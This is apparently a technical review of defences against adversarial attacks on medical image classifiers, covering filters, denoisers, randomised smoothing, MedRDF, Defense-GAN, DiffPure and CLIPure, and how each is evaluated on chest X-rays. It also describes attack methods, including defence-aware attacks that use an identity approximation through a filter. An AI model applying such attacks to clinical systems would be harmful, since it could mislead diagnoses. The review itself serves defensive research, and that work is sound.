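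A Gaussian filter replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it and itself. A common 3×3 version weights the centre 4, each side neighbour 2 and each corner 1, then divides the sum by 16. This cancels a checkerboard perturbation exactly (4 − 8 + 4 = 0), but it blurs edges and only weakens isolated specks. A bilateral filter also multiplies each weight by a factor that shrinks as the brightness difference d grows, for example exp(−d²/200). It still averages pixels of similar brightness, but pixels across an edge have almost no influence on each other. A neighbour 38 brightness steps darker than the altered pixel gets 0.07% of its usual weight, so the filter leaves both the altered pixel and the microcalcification almost unchanged.

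| 3×3 filter | Altered pixel (140) becomes | Microcalcification (190) becomes | Checkerboard of ±1 on flat tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 102 | 103 | unchanged |
| Gaussian | 111 | 124 | removed |
| Bilateral | 140 | 190 | almost entirely removed |

None of the three filters removes a smooth perturbation. If the attacker brightens a whole region by one step, the region is still one step brighter after any of the filters is applied.

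Xu, Evans and Qi combined median filtering with a reduction in the number of brightness levels. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) explains the reasoning: median filtering removes large changes to a few pixels, and coarser brightness levels remove small changes to many pixels. The same paper presents attacks that survived each method.

Non-local means searches beyond the immediate neighbourhood for patches similar to the one it is processing and averages them. Repeated anatomy, such as the edges of several ribs, survives because the patches being averaged are nearly identical. An unusual lesion has few good matches, so the filter may leave it alone or mix it with healthy tissue, depending on how strictly the filter defines similarity.

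Total-variation minimisation looks for the simplest image that still agrees with the input. Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, first dropped each pixel with a probability of 0.5 and then solved

min over z of ‖M ⊙ (z − x)‖₂ + λ · TV(z)

where x is the input, z is the new image and M is 1 for the pixels they kept and 0 for the rest. TV(z) measures the brightness differences between neighbouring pixels, and they set λ to 0.03. In the simplest version, which adds up absolute differences, one pixel that stands out by h contributes 4h. A 10×10 lesion that stands out by h contributes 40h, which is only 0.4h per pixel. The minimisation therefore flattens a speck much more readily than a large lesion, and the random selection drops a one-pixel microcalcification half the time anyway.

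Guo and colleagues noticed that the method also altered textured regions, but they expected little harm because nobody had designed those changes to mislead the classifier. That is reasonable for photographs of everyday objects, but less so for a lung disease that shows up as texture. The method is also slow, according to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), because every image needs its own optimisation.

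JPEG compression divides an image into 8×8 blocks, describes each block as a mixture of 64 wave patterns and rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a fixed step. At quality 75, the setting that Guo and colleagues used, the standard table has a step of 8 for the block's average and about 50 for the finest pattern. The microcalcification is about 87 brightness levels above its surroundings and contributes at most 22 to any one pattern. On a flat background, its finest component is therefore less than half a step and rounds to zero, which blurs the speck. Brightening the whole block by one level changes the strength of the average by 8, which is one full step, so that perturbation remains after compression.

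### Denoisers that learn from examples

A trained denoiser can learn what a particular kind of image normally looks like. The basic design is the autoencoder, in which one network (the encoder) compresses the image into a shorter list of numbers and another (the decoder) rebuilds the image from that list. A denoising autoencoder D learns from pairs of noisy and clean images. Kalaria, Hazra and Chakrabarti (2022), in *Towards Adversarial Purification using Denoising AutoEncoders*, minimise the mean squared error

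L = mean of (D(x + σn) − x)²

where n is random Gaussian noise. They draw a new noise strength σ for each training example so that the network does not learn to remove only one strength.

A denoising autoencoder should leave a clean image unchanged, but it blurs some real detail as if it were noise. In one example from Kalaria and colleagues, a perturbation makes a classifier label an airplane as a truck, and after denoising the classifier labels it as a ship. They therefore adjust the input image in small gradient steps that reduce the difference between the image and its reconstruction, rather than using the autoencoder's output directly. This preserves more detail but takes more computation.

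The noise used in training limits what a denoiser learns to remove. Tsai, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Defense for Medical Images*, trained an autoencoder on impulse noise, which replaces isolated pixels with extreme values, and tested it on attacks that change very few pixels. They warn that this does not guarantee robustness to attacks such as PGD or AutoAttack. A developer can train on PGD images instead, but the denoiser then learns the patterns that PGD produces against a particular classifier. A new attack on the denoiser and classifier together may produce different patterns.

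MagNet, which Meng and Chen proposed in 2017, uses autoencoders to detect and correct attacked images. Its detector rejects images that lie far from normal ones. Its "reformer" passes the remaining images through an autoencoder trained on normal images, which should move a slightly perturbed image closer to them. Xu, Evans and Qi note that the classifier does not have to change, because the decoder restores the original image format. The reformer is similar to generative purification, which uses GANs and diffusion models for the same purpose.

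When an autoencoder compresses an image to remove a perturbation, it can also remove a lesion. In *Enhanced Countering Adversarial Attacks via Input Denoising and Feature Restoring*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argue that an autoencoder's narrow middle may block the fine detail needed to rebuild high-resolution images. They use a U-Net, which connects the encoder's layers directly to the matching decoder layers. These connections help preserve small structures, but they also let the perturbation bypass the narrow middle, so the network has to learn which details to suppress.

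### Why the guided denoiser compares features

A denoiser can produce an image very close to the original and still fail to protect the classifier. In the linear example, a perturbation of 1/255 per pixel moved the score by 1.97. If a denoiser removes 90% of that perturbation, each pixel is wrong by only 0.1/255, but the remaining errors all shift the score in the same direction and move it by 0.197. If a second denoiser removes the whole perturbation but introduces random errors of 1/255, its pixel error is ten times larger, yet the score typically moves by about 0.009. Training on pixel error would favour the first denoiser, although the second typically leaves a score change about 22 times smaller.

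The high-level representation guided denoiser, which Liao and colleagues designed, deals with this by changing the loss. Kansal, Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *Defending against adversarial attacks on Covid-19 classifier*, applied it to chest X-rays. If x is the clean image and x̂ is the denoised version of its attacked copy, the two losses are

pixel loss = ‖x − x̂‖

guided loss = ‖f_l(x) − f_l(x̂)‖

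where f_l(x) is the list of values that the classifier computes at layer l. In the logit-guided version, these are the class scores just before the classifier converts them into probabilities. Training adjusts only the denoiser, while the classifier stays fixed and supplies the values to compare. The denoiser is a U-Net that predicts a correction and adds it to the image, so it does not have to redraw the anatomy.

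A small guided loss does not ensure that the image still looks right to a clinician, because many different images can produce similar class scores. Kansal and colleagues also tried adding the pixel loss to the guided loss to limit distortion. Li and colleagues instead train their denoiser on the classifier's ordinary diagnostic loss, which requires the correct label but does not directly compare the denoised image with the clean one.

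Denoising can also happen inside the classifier. Ashraf, Siddiqi and Farooq (2024), in *Auto encoder-based defense mechanism against popular adversarial attacks in deep learning*, review a design by Xue and colleagues that embeds an autoencoder in the network and trains its high-level features to stay the same under general noise. This requires retraining the classifier, which Li and colleagues avoid by inserting a second U-Net after the feature-extraction layers. They train it on blends of features from correctly and incorrectly classified images, so that it moves damaged features back towards the correct class.

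### The guarantee from randomised smoothing

A filter or denoiser that has resisted every attack so far may still fail against the next one. Randomised smoothing can rule out a whole range of perturbations, including ones that nobody has tried. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any classifier f, add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of an image x, classify every copy and return the most common answer:

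g(x) = the class c with the highest P(f(x + η) = c), where η ~ N(0, σ²I)

If f gives the winning class for at least a share p of all possible noisy copies, and p is above one half, then no perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can change the answer. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve.

The proof considers the worst classifier that is consistent with p. A perturbation δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. The classifier that loses the most votes from this shift has a flat decision boundary at right angles to δ, which lies Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations from the centre of the original cloud. The shift moves the centre ‖δ‖₂/σ standard deviations towards the boundary, so the winning class keeps a share of

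Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ)

This share is above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). Every other classifier with the same p keeps at least as large a share, so the guarantee holds for deep networks too. Cohen and colleagues also prove that nobody can certify a larger radius from p alone.

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and R is 0.58. An attacker who spreads a change of that size evenly over the 50,176 pixels of a 224×224 grey image can alter each pixel by 0.58/224, or about 0.66/255. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover every attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255, whose ℓ2 norm can reach 0.88, and falls far short for a budget of 8/255, where the norm can reach 7.0. It is more useful against concentrated changes, since it covers a change of about 15/255 to every pixel in a 10×10 patch.

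Faint lesions also limit the certified radius. Adding a 10×10-pixel lesion that is 0.01 brighter than its surroundings changes an image by an ℓ2 norm of only 0.1, so a classifier that distinguishes the images with and without the lesion cannot have a certified radius above 0.1 for either.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a deep network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate a lower bound from noisy copies. They used 100,000 copies and accepted a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. With σ = 0.25, even 10,000 copies that all receive the same label certify a radius of 0.80 at that confidence, short of the 0.88 needed to cover a change of 1/255 in every pixel. With 100,000 such copies, the radius is 0.95. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took them 110 seconds, while a prediction from 100 copies, without a certified radius, took 0.15 seconds.

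On ImageNet, their smoothed classifier with σ = 0.25 classified 67% of clean photographs correctly, and for 49% it was both correct and certified to a radius of 0.5. Spread evenly over the three colour values of every pixel, that radius allows a change of only about 0.33/255 per value. The certificate shows only that the answer is stable, so a wrong diagnosis can have a large certified radius too. An attacker can also use a perturbation just inside the radius to bring the vote close to a tie, which makes the prediction procedure abstain more often.

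Noise with σ = 0.25 typically moves a pixel by tens of brightness levels, and a network trained only on clean scans may not recognise much through it. Cohen and colleagues trained their networks on noisy images. *Certified PEFTSmoothing* (2024) describes an alternative, denoised smoothing, which avoids training the classifier from scratch by cleaning each noisy copy with a denoiser before passing it to the existing classifier. The theorem assumes nothing about f, so the guarantee still holds when f is the denoiser and classifier combined. Even a median filter can be part of a certified system if the developer adds the Gaussian noise, the vote and the statistical bound. Gaussian noise certifies only an ℓ2 distance, and *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) reports that researchers have been working on guarantees for other kinds of perturbation.

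### MedRDF and its confidence score

MedRDF applies a similar procedure to medical classifiers already in use. It makes 10,000 noisy copies of the scan, denoises each one, classifies them all and takes a majority vote. Xu, Zhang and Zhang prefer salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, followed by a median filter. Denoising can be essential. One of their networks classified 93.4% of clean chest X-rays correctly, but only 28.2% after they added this noise, no better than guessing among three classes. With the median filter, accuracy recovered to 85.6%.

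The procedure abstains if a statistical test cannot separate the two leading classes. It also reports a confidence score, the Robust Metric:

RM = K · (n_A − n_B)/n

Here K is the number of possible diagnoses, n is the number of copies, and n_A and n_B are the votes for the two leading classes. If 8,000 of 10,000 copies are labelled COVID-19, 1,500 viral pneumonia and 500 normal, the score is 3 × 6,500/10,000 = 1.95. Xu, Zhang and Zhang suggest that doctors re-examine cases below a threshold, which they set at 1 for three diagnoses. A score of 1 means that the winning class has at least five ninths of the votes. The maximum score is K, so a score of 1.95 represents a smaller lead when there are seven diagnoses.

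The score can be high even when the classifier misses a lesion. If a 3×3 median filter removes a one-pixel microcalcification from practically every copy, the classifier may give the same wrong diagnosis for those copies, and the score will be high no matter how many copies are made.

MedRDF also has a mathematical guarantee, but it covers only the sampling. It limits to 0.1% the chance that the procedure returns a different label from the one an unlimited number of copies would give. An attacker can still change the label that unlimited copies would give, and the guarantee does not limit how small a perturbation could do this. The radius formula does not apply to salt-and-pepper noise. It would apply to the version of MedRDF that uses Gaussian noise, but with σ = 0.1 on a 0–1 scale, 10,000 unanimous copies would certify a radius of only 0.32, or about 0.36/255 per pixel on a 224×224 grey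 image. Any robustness that Xu, Zhang and Zhang measured at their test budget of 8/255 is therefore an experimental result without a certificate.

| Method | What needs training | Guarantee against a perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Classical filters and JPEG | Nothing | None |
| Denoising autoencoder, MagNet's reformer | The autoencoder | None |
| Guided denoiser | The denoiser, using the classifier's internal values | None |
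| Autoencoder embedded in the classifier | The whole classifier | None |
| MedRDF with salt-and-pepper noise | Nothing | None (it bounds only the sampling error) |
| Randomised smoothing with Gaussian noise | The classifier on noisy images, or a separate denoiser | ℓ2 radius σΦ⁻¹(p), at a stated confidence |

### Locked devices and attacks through the filter

A filter returns an image in the same format as its input, so a developer can place it in front of an existing classifier without changing its parameters. This suits a certified device whose software is locked after approval. A hospital could run a classical filter or MedRDF with only the device's output labels, whereas training a guided denoiser requires access to the classifier's internal values. The complete system still needs testing, because the classifier now receives images that differ from those used to validate it. Leaving the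 classifier unchanged may also weaken the defence. Guo and colleagues found total-variation minimisation most effective when they trained the network on filtered images.

To preserve the diagnosis, a filter has to return clean images nearly unchanged, which makes it close to the identity function on those images. An attacker can exploit this by passing an image through the filter and the classifier, computing the gradient of the loss with respect to the filtered image, and applying that gradient to the original image as if the filter had done nothing. Because the two images are similar, a change that raises the loss for one usually raises it for the other. Repeating these steps gives a version of PGD that attacks the filter and classifier together.

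This approach gets around gradient masking. JPEG's rounding, for example, gives the same output for most very small changes to the input, so its exact derivative is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no direction to follow. Guo and colleagues expected non-differentiable operations and randomness to make their defences hard to circumvent, but an attacker can use the identity approximation for the non-differentiable operations and average gradients over many random draws to handle the randomness. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists this combination as a known attack on non-differentiable purifiers, but one that is ineffective against diffusion models.

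An attacker doesn't need the identity approximation against a denoising autoencoder. Kalaria and colleagues point out that these autoencoders are differentiable, so the attacker can compute the gradient through the denoiser and the classifier together. A developer could make the approximation less accurate by choosing a stronger filter, but even a 3×3 median filter can erase a microcalcification.

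## Generative purification: rebuilding the image with a GAN or a diffusion model

A generative purifier moves the whole image towards images that are likely under a statistical model of clean scans, whereas a filter removes whatever looks like noise. Almost every random setting of the 50,176 pixels in a 224×224 grey image looks like static, so chest X-rays fill only a tiny part of the space of possible images. *Reversing Skin Cancer Adversarial Examples by Multiscale Diffusive and Denoising Aggregation Mechanism* (Wang, Li and Shen, 2022) describes a popular hypothesis that attacked images lie outside the region where clean images are common. If so, a model that gives each image x a probability p(x) can undo an attack by changing the image in the direction that raises log p(x). *NAPPure* (2025) divides these methods into two components, an estimate of the probability and a rule for updating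 the image.

Developers usually train the generative model on clean images alone, so they don't have to guess the attack or alter the classifier. Evidence is mixed, though, on whether such a model rates attacked images as less likely than clean ones. In *CLIPure*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025) attacked 512 everyday photographs and used a strong generative model of pixels to estimate the likelihood of the clean and attacked versions. The two sets of estimates were hard to tell apart.

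A likely image may also be wrong for the patient. If healthy lungs are far more common than lungs with a nodule, raising p(x) without limit will tend to remove the nodule. Every purifier must therefore keep its output close to the input.

### Defense-GAN step by step

Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, built a purifier from a generative adversarial network (GAN), which is a pair of networks that compete during training. The generator G turns a short list of random numbers z, the latent code, into an image. The discriminator D gives each image a score, and training pushes the scores of real images up and those of generated images down, while the generator learns to raise the scores of its own images:

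min over G, max over D of E[D(x)] − E[D(G(z))]

After training on clean images, the developer keeps only the generator. When an image x arrives, the defence works as follows:

1. Draw R random latent codes.
2. Improve each code with L gradient steps that reduce ‖G(z) − x‖², the squared difference between the generated image and the input.
3. Take the code z* with the smallest difference and give G(z*), not x, to the classifier.

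More steps bring the output closer to the input, but a long search also reproduces part of the perturbation. Samangouei and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits with ten starting codes and an FGSM transfer attack at a budget of 0.3. Accuracy on attacked digits rose from 79.6% after 25 steps to 93.3% after 400, then fell to 90.8% after 1,600. Accuracy on clean digits rose from 92.7% to 99.6% over the same range. A search from one random code can get stuck at a poor match, so restarts help. With 100 steps, accuracy on clean digits was 70.4% with one start and 99.7% with 20.

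A simple linear generator shows why the search removes a perturbation. Suppose every output is an average scan plus a mixture of 100 fixed patterns. For a scan of 50,176 pixels, the closest output to an attacked image then keeps only about 4.5% of a random perturbation's length (√(100/50,176)). But an attacker who knows the patterns can build a perturbation from them, and the search will not remove any of it. The search also shrinks a lesion that the patterns cannot reproduce, just as it shrinks a random perturbation.

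In theory, purification should not harm clean images, because under ideal training the average distance between a clean image and the GAN's closest output shrinks to zero. But a small average can hide rare failures. The average would be only 0.1 if one scan in a hundred had a distance of 10 and the rest had a distance of zero. Samangouei and colleagues tested digits, clothing and small photographs of faces, but no medical images, and they warn that a badly trained GAN lowers accuracy on both clean and attacked images.

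### Image-to-image GANs trained on pairs

An image-to-image GAN needs no search. Its generator takes the attacked image as input and produces a cleaned one in a single pass. Developers train it on pairs consisting of an attacked image x + δ and its clean original x, typically with a loss of the form

λ · ‖G(x + δ) − x‖₁ + a penalty if the discriminator recognises the output as generated

If the patient has a lesion, the clean target shows it, so erasing the lesion increases the first term of the generator's loss. The increase is small because a 10×10 lesion covers only 0.2% of a 224×224 image. The second term rewards realistic texture whether or not that texture appears in the patient's clean image.

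Training on the pairs also makes the defence specific to the attacks that produced them, just as training on PGD images makes a denoising autoencoder specific to PGD. Defense-GAN avoids this weakness because its generator trains without attacked images.

### DiffPure: adding noise and removing it

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, replaced the search with a diffusion model, which learns to turn noise into images by removing a little of the noise at a time. Their method, DiffPure, first mixes the incoming image xₐ with Gaussian noise n:

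x(t*) = √α · xₐ + √(1 − α) · n

The stopping time t*, between 0 and 1, determines how much noise goes in. As t* grows, α falls from 1 towards 0 according to

α = exp(−∫ β(s) ds), taken from 0 to t*

where β(s) is the rate at which noise enters. In the usual schedule, β rises steadily from 0.1 to 20, and t* = 0.1 gives an α of about 0.90, so the noise has a variance of about 0.10.

The reverse process then runs time backwards from t* to 0:

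dx = −½ β(t) · [x + 2s(x, t)] dt + √β(t) dw

The network s(x, t) estimates the score, the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable. The term dw is fresh random noise, so the same scan gives a slightly different result each time. Nie and colleagues used time steps of 0.001, so t* = 0.1 requires 100 passes through the network. The classifier receives the final image.

A case with one Gaussian feature, which Nie and colleagues use to check their gradients, also shows what the reverse process keeps. If the feature has variance v among clean images, the share of an input's deviation from the average that survives, on average, is

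αv / (1 − α + αv)

With α = 0.9, a feature that varies widely between patients (v = 1) keeps 90% of its deviation, and one that hardly varies (v = 0.01) keeps about 8%. Purification therefore shrinks an attack's perturbation if it lies along directions in which clean images hardly vary. It may also shrink a sign of disease that almost no training image contains, for the same reason.

### What the noise theorem guarantees

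The theoretical case for DiffPure is a theorem that added noise brings clean and attacked images closer together. If p_t and q_t are the distributions of clean and attacked images after noise has been entering until time t, then

∂/∂t KL(p_t ‖ q_t) ≤ 0

with equality only if the two distributions are already identical. The theorem gives no figure for how close they are at t*. It also holds for any two starting distributions, so it applies equally to X-rays with a nodule and X-rays without one.

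Nie and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the distance between the purified image and the clean original. The limit grows with t*, which is a reason to stop adding noise early, but it is too loose to guarantee that a lesion survives purification. For a 224×224 greyscale image with 10% noise variance, the random-noise term alone allows a typical difference of about 60 brightness levels per pixel.

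Diffusion models normally use pixels scaled from −1 to 1, which doubles a perturbation of 8/255 on the 0–1 scale to 16/255, or 0.063. Noise with a variance of 0.1 has a standard deviation of 0.316, about five times the size of the perturbation. A faint lesion's contrast of 0.01 also doubles, to 0.02, so the standard deviation of the noise at a single pixel is about 16 times the lesion's contrast.

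Most of the protection has to come from the reverse process, which must remove the perturbation along with the noise. In the earlier linear example, a perturbation of 8/255 moves the classifier's score by about 15.7 (eight times 1.97), while noise of this strength typically moves it by only 0.35, even though the noise is larger at each pixel. The reverse process is also needed to make the image readable again. When Ankile, Midgley and Weisshaar (2023), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested the noise alone in front of a tissue classifier, accuracy on clean images fell from 87% to 66%.

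Choosing t* is therefore a compromise. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, note that too much noise removes the content of the image and too little leaves the perturbation. On CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues found that clean accuracy fell steadily as t* grew, while robust accuracy rose and then fell. The best t* ranged from 0.075 to 0.15, depending on the kind of attack. A hospital would have to choose one value without knowing which attack to expect.

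### Why diffusion replaced GANs

GANs are prone to mode collapse, producing only some of the kinds of image in their training set. For a medical purifier, the missing kinds could well be the rare diagnoses. Diffusion models tend to cover the training data more completely and produce better images. *NAPPure* attributes their dominance to image quality. DiffPure also starts from the input, so it does not depend on finding a good starting code.

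Nie and colleagues compared the two approaches on photographs of faces, using a classifier for eyeglasses and a defence-aware attack at 16/255. Robust accuracy was 75.0% with the best GAN purifier and 90.6% with DiffPure, and clean accuracy was near 94% for both. A purifier built on a variational autoencoder, a generative version of the autoencoder, had 99.4% clean accuracy but 0% robust accuracy, as would happen if it copied its input closely enough to keep the perturbation. These 2022 figures explain why researchers switched to diffusion, but they depend on how well the attack used then worked against each purifier. By June 2026, the survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) described DiffPure as the canonical diffusion-based defence for images.

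However, DiffPure is slow, and Nie and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot defend against colour changes because it is sensitive to colour. That limitation matters more for skin photographs and stained tissue than for X-rays. DiffPure's randomness could also change the diagnosis of a borderline scan from one run to the next, but making the reverse process deterministic cut robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 70.6% to 39.9% under defence-aware AutoAttack at 8/255.

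### A multiscale method for skin images

Wang, Li and Shen wanted a defence that could run on a mobile device without any training. Their method, which they explain as fighting fire with fire, keeps the forward half of diffusion and replaces the learned reverse half with total-variation denoising. It works on four copies of the image, at a quarter, half, full and double size. Each round has three operations:

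1. Add a little Gaussian noise to every copy.
2. Denoise each copy by total-variation minimisation.
3. Average each copy with those at the neighbouring sizes.

After the last round, the method returns all the copies to the original size and averages them. It splits the total noise variance of 0.125 evenly between the rounds because simple denoisers cannot remove heavy noise in one go. The different sizes are meant to preserve the textures and outlines that skin diagnosis relies on.

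This procedure has no model of what skin looks like, so it is closer to a filter than to DiffPure. It will not remove a lesion just because it is rare in a training set, but total-variation denoising flattens small specks and fine texture in images of both rare and common diagnoses.

The settings also depended on the strength of the attack, which a clinic would not know. Wang and colleagues searched for the best number of rounds at each attack budget, and used five at 2/255 and three at 6/255. They chose the amount of noise to keep clean accuracy above 65%, which they consider comparable to clinicians, whereas accuracy without the defence was 82.0%. About half of the 25,331 images in their data set show ordinary moles, so a program that always answers "mole" would score about 51% on the same mix. They report good results against attacks on the classifier, but no results for a defence-aware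 attack.

### Purifying features instead of pixels

CLIPure leaves the image alone and purifies the list of numbers that CLIP, the general image–text model, computes from it. In the simpler version, CLIPure-Cos, the defence compares the image's list z with the list z̄ for an unfinished description, "a photo of a." It then adjusts the direction of z in small steps that increase the cosine similarity

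cos(z, z̄)

before CLIP compares z with the real labels. The similarity acts as a cheap stand-in for log p(x). CLIPure-Diff estimates the likelihood with a diffusion model of CLIP's lists instead. Both versions adjust only the direction of z, because its length plays no part in CLIP's comparisons. When Zhang and colleagues let the length vary as well, they struggled to get more than 10% robust accuracy on ImageNet.

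Zhang and colleagues chose this space because the measured difference between the likelihoods of clean and attacked images was several orders of magnitude larger there than in pixel space. However, the attacks in that comparison targeted CLIP without the defence, and an attacker could look for a perturbation whose features seem ordinary. They acknowledge that their main experiments did not include a genuine adaptive attack and that their set-up obscured the gradient, so the high robust accuracies in the paper are not evidence of robustness.

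CLIPure never redraws the scan, so it cannot erase a lesion from the image. It can still weaken the features that represent the lesion, and a clinician would have no purified image to inspect for the damage. It also works only with CLIP-style classifiers, which excludes most of the medical networks described so far.

### Running time per image

| Method | Test images | Graphics processor | Seconds per image |
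|---|---|---|---|
| Defense-GAN, 50 steps, one start | Digits and clothing | TITAN X | 0.14 |
| DiffPure, t* = 0.1 | CIFAR-10 | V100 | 10.6 |
| DiffPure, t* = 0.1 | ImageNet | V100 | 11.1 |
| DiffPure, timed by Zhang and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | RTX 4090 | 2.2 |
| CLIPure-Diff | CIFAR-10 | RTX 4090 | 0.01 |
| CLIPure-Cos | CIFAR-10 | RTX 4090 | 0.0004 |

The rows are comparable only where the processor and the images match. On the RTX 4090, DiffPure took more than 5,000 times as long as CLIPure-Cos, which added only 14% to the time CLIP takes by itself. Defense-GAN's time is roughly proportional to the number of steps, so the 200 steps in its main experiments would take about half a second. Wang and colleagues say DiffPure takes a few minutes per image on a GPU server, far longer than either measurement in the table.

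Whether 11 seconds per image is too slow depends on the department. On one V100, purifying 500 chest X-rays a day would take about an hour and a half, and purifying one pathology slide cut into 10,000 patches about 31 hours. In *NADD*, Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026) call existing diffusion purifiers "impractically slow". Consistency distillation, which *DBLP* (2025) applies to purification, can speed them up by training a network to cover many reverse steps at once.

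### The risk of erasing or inventing lesions

A purifier can only rebuild what its model has learned. If the training scans are mostly healthy, the most likely clean version of a noisy scan is usually a healthy one, so purification may remove a rare finding along with the perturbation. A model trained on many examples of a lesion may make the opposite error and add one where the noise resembles it.

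An idealised case shows how large these errors can be. Suppose a 10×10 lesion, if present, always appears in the same place, and the rest of the scan is known exactly. Suppose also that the reverse process is perfect, so it draws a lesion exactly as often as the noisy image and the training data justify. The table gives contrast on a 0–1 scale.

| Lesion contrast | Noise variance | Lesions kept if 1% of training scans had one | Lesions kept if 50% had one | Healthy scans given a lesion if 50% of training scans had one |
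|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10% | 1% | 54% | 46% |
| 0.01 | 2% | 6% | 67% | 33% |
| 0.05 | 10% | 49% | 90% | 10% |
| 0.05 | 2% | over 99% | over 99% | under 1% |

A better network would not help with the first row, because the noise has destroyed almost all the evidence of the lesion. Real lesions can appear anywhere, which makes them harder to recover than the one in this example. But many are larger or stand out more, and DiffPure should have little trouble preserving an enlarged heart.

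Developers can respond by adding less noise. Ankile and colleagues purified patches of lymph-node tissue with t* = 0.04, which corresponds to a noise variance of about 2% on the usual schedule. But with less noise, the reverse process has less opportunity to remove a perturbation, and current research on robustness is moving toward more noise. Nguyen and colleagues argue that low noise limits the robustness of existing purifiers, so they add more and use a correction to keep the result near the original image.

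Another option is to train the purifier on more diseased scans. In the idealised case, this preserves most lesions of moderate contrast, but for faint lesions the main effect is that the purifier erases fewer and invents more. A purifier trained on a set in which half the scans show disease would be poorly suited to a screening programme where only one patient in a hundred has it. Adding diseased scans also cannot help with a finding that none of the training scans contain.

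The most promising response is to condition the reverse process on the input, which gives the model information that the noise has hidden. At each step, the purifier moves the image slightly towards the input scan. *Diffusion models meet image counter-forensics* (2023) describes this guidance as a way to add noise for long enough to remove the perturbation while keeping the result similar to the input. However, the input also contains the perturbation, so strong guidance can bring it back, just as too many search steps do in Defense-GAN. When Nie and colleagues tested a different sampler with an adjustable pull towards the input, it worked best with almost no pull. *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification* (2024) observed that conditional methods still lacked basic evaluation.

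There is little evidence on whether real lesions survive purification. The tissue patches used by Ankile and colleagues are a demanding test in principle, because a patch counts as cancerous if a single pixel in its central region shows tumour. Accuracy on clean patches stayed close to the classifier's 87% without purification, which suggests that most of the visible cancer survived. The two classes were equally common in that data set, so the purifier was probably trained on plenty of tumour images. Ankile and colleagues also found that purification "destroyed some details", and they circled the changes on one example, but they did not measure how many tumour regions survived.

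Overall accuracy can barely change even when a purifier erases small lesions. If 2% of the cancerous patches contain only a few tumour pixels and the purifier erases the cancer in all of them, accuracy on a balanced test set falls by at most one percentage point. A direct test would be to outline each lesion in the original scan and compare its size and contrast before and after purification, with separate results for rare findings. It would also include a count of the lesions that appear in healthy scans after purification.

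## Tests in which the attacker ignores the defence

A defence-unaware test can compare any number of filters and purifiers using one set of adversarial images made against the undefended classifier. The scores measure how well each defence protects a hospital against an attacker who has a copy of its classifier but does not know about the defence.

Most medical research on denoising and purification tests defences against attackers who ignore them. *The security of deep learning defenses in medical imaging* (2024) states that no earlier medical study considered an informed attacker who adapts the attack to the defence. The denoising and purification studies below largely support this claim, and one of them describes its attacks as adaptive.

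A defence should score better than guessing in these tests. If a test has two equally common classes and an attack has cut accuracy to 6%, a defence that erases the image will raise accuracy to 50%. Accuracy should also fall or stay level as the attack budget grows, because an attacker who may change each pixel by up to 0.05 can still change it by only 0.01. If accuracy rises with the budget, the attack has used the larger budget poorly, and the higher score is not robust accuracy. Several of the published results fail one of these two checks.

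### Denoisers on chest X-rays

Kansal and colleagues tested the guided denoiser on CovidX, a public collection of chest X-rays labelled normal, pneumonia or COVID-19. The collection had only about 1,600 COVID-19 images, so they added flipped and rotated copies to reach 4,000, matching the number they used for each of the other classes. Their classifier was VGG-19, a 19-layer network pretrained on everyday photographs. They attacked each image with FGSM or PGD, using a random maximum perturbation between 0.8 and 8, presumably in brightness steps out of 255 (0.003 to 0.031). Accuracy fell from 91% to 8% under both attacks.

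A denoiser trained on pixel error left accuracy at 8%. One trained to restore the classifier's class scores raised it to 82%, and one trained on both losses raised it to 76%. The pixel loss failed, as one would expect from the linear example. But the denoiser had trained on the same two attacks against the same network, so the 82% was measured on a kind of perturbation it had already seen. Kansal and colleagues do not report accuracy on clean images with the denoiser switched on.

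They also tested CovidNet, a network of a different design that does the same job, on the adversarial images they had made for VGG-19. Without a defence, its accuracy fell from 87% to 64% under FGSM and to 67% under PGD. With the VGG-19 denoiser in front of CovidNet, accuracy dropped to 33%.

The scores for each diagnosis show how bad that 33% is. The F1 score of a class combines recall (the share of its cases that the classifier finds) with precision (the share of its labels that are right). It was 0.50 for normal images and 0.00 for both pneumonia and COVID-19. Suppose that the three classes are equally common and that a classifier labels every image normal. Its recall for normal images is 1, its precision is ⅓, and

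F1 = 2 × 1 × ⅓ / (1 + ⅓) = 0.50

The denoiser seems to have made CovidNet classify almost every patient as healthy. An undefended CovidNet would have done much better on the same attacked images.

Kansal and colleagues use "white box" to mean that the denoiser protects the classifier it was built for, as in the VGG-19 test, and "black box" to mean that it protects a different classifier, as in the CovidNet test. The attack did not pass through the denoiser in either test.

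Ashraf and colleagues tested an autoencoder on chest X-rays of children aged one to five, labelled normal, bacterial pneumonia or viral pneumonia. They trained it on 3,000 clean images, so it did not depend on a particular attack. Their three classifiers, VGG-16, VGG-19 and a combination of two smaller networks, had reported accuracies of 83% to 86% on clean images. Under FGSM and PGD, accuracy was between 28% and 38% at every perturbation budget from 0.001 to 0.4. With the autoencoder, it was between 31% and 49%.

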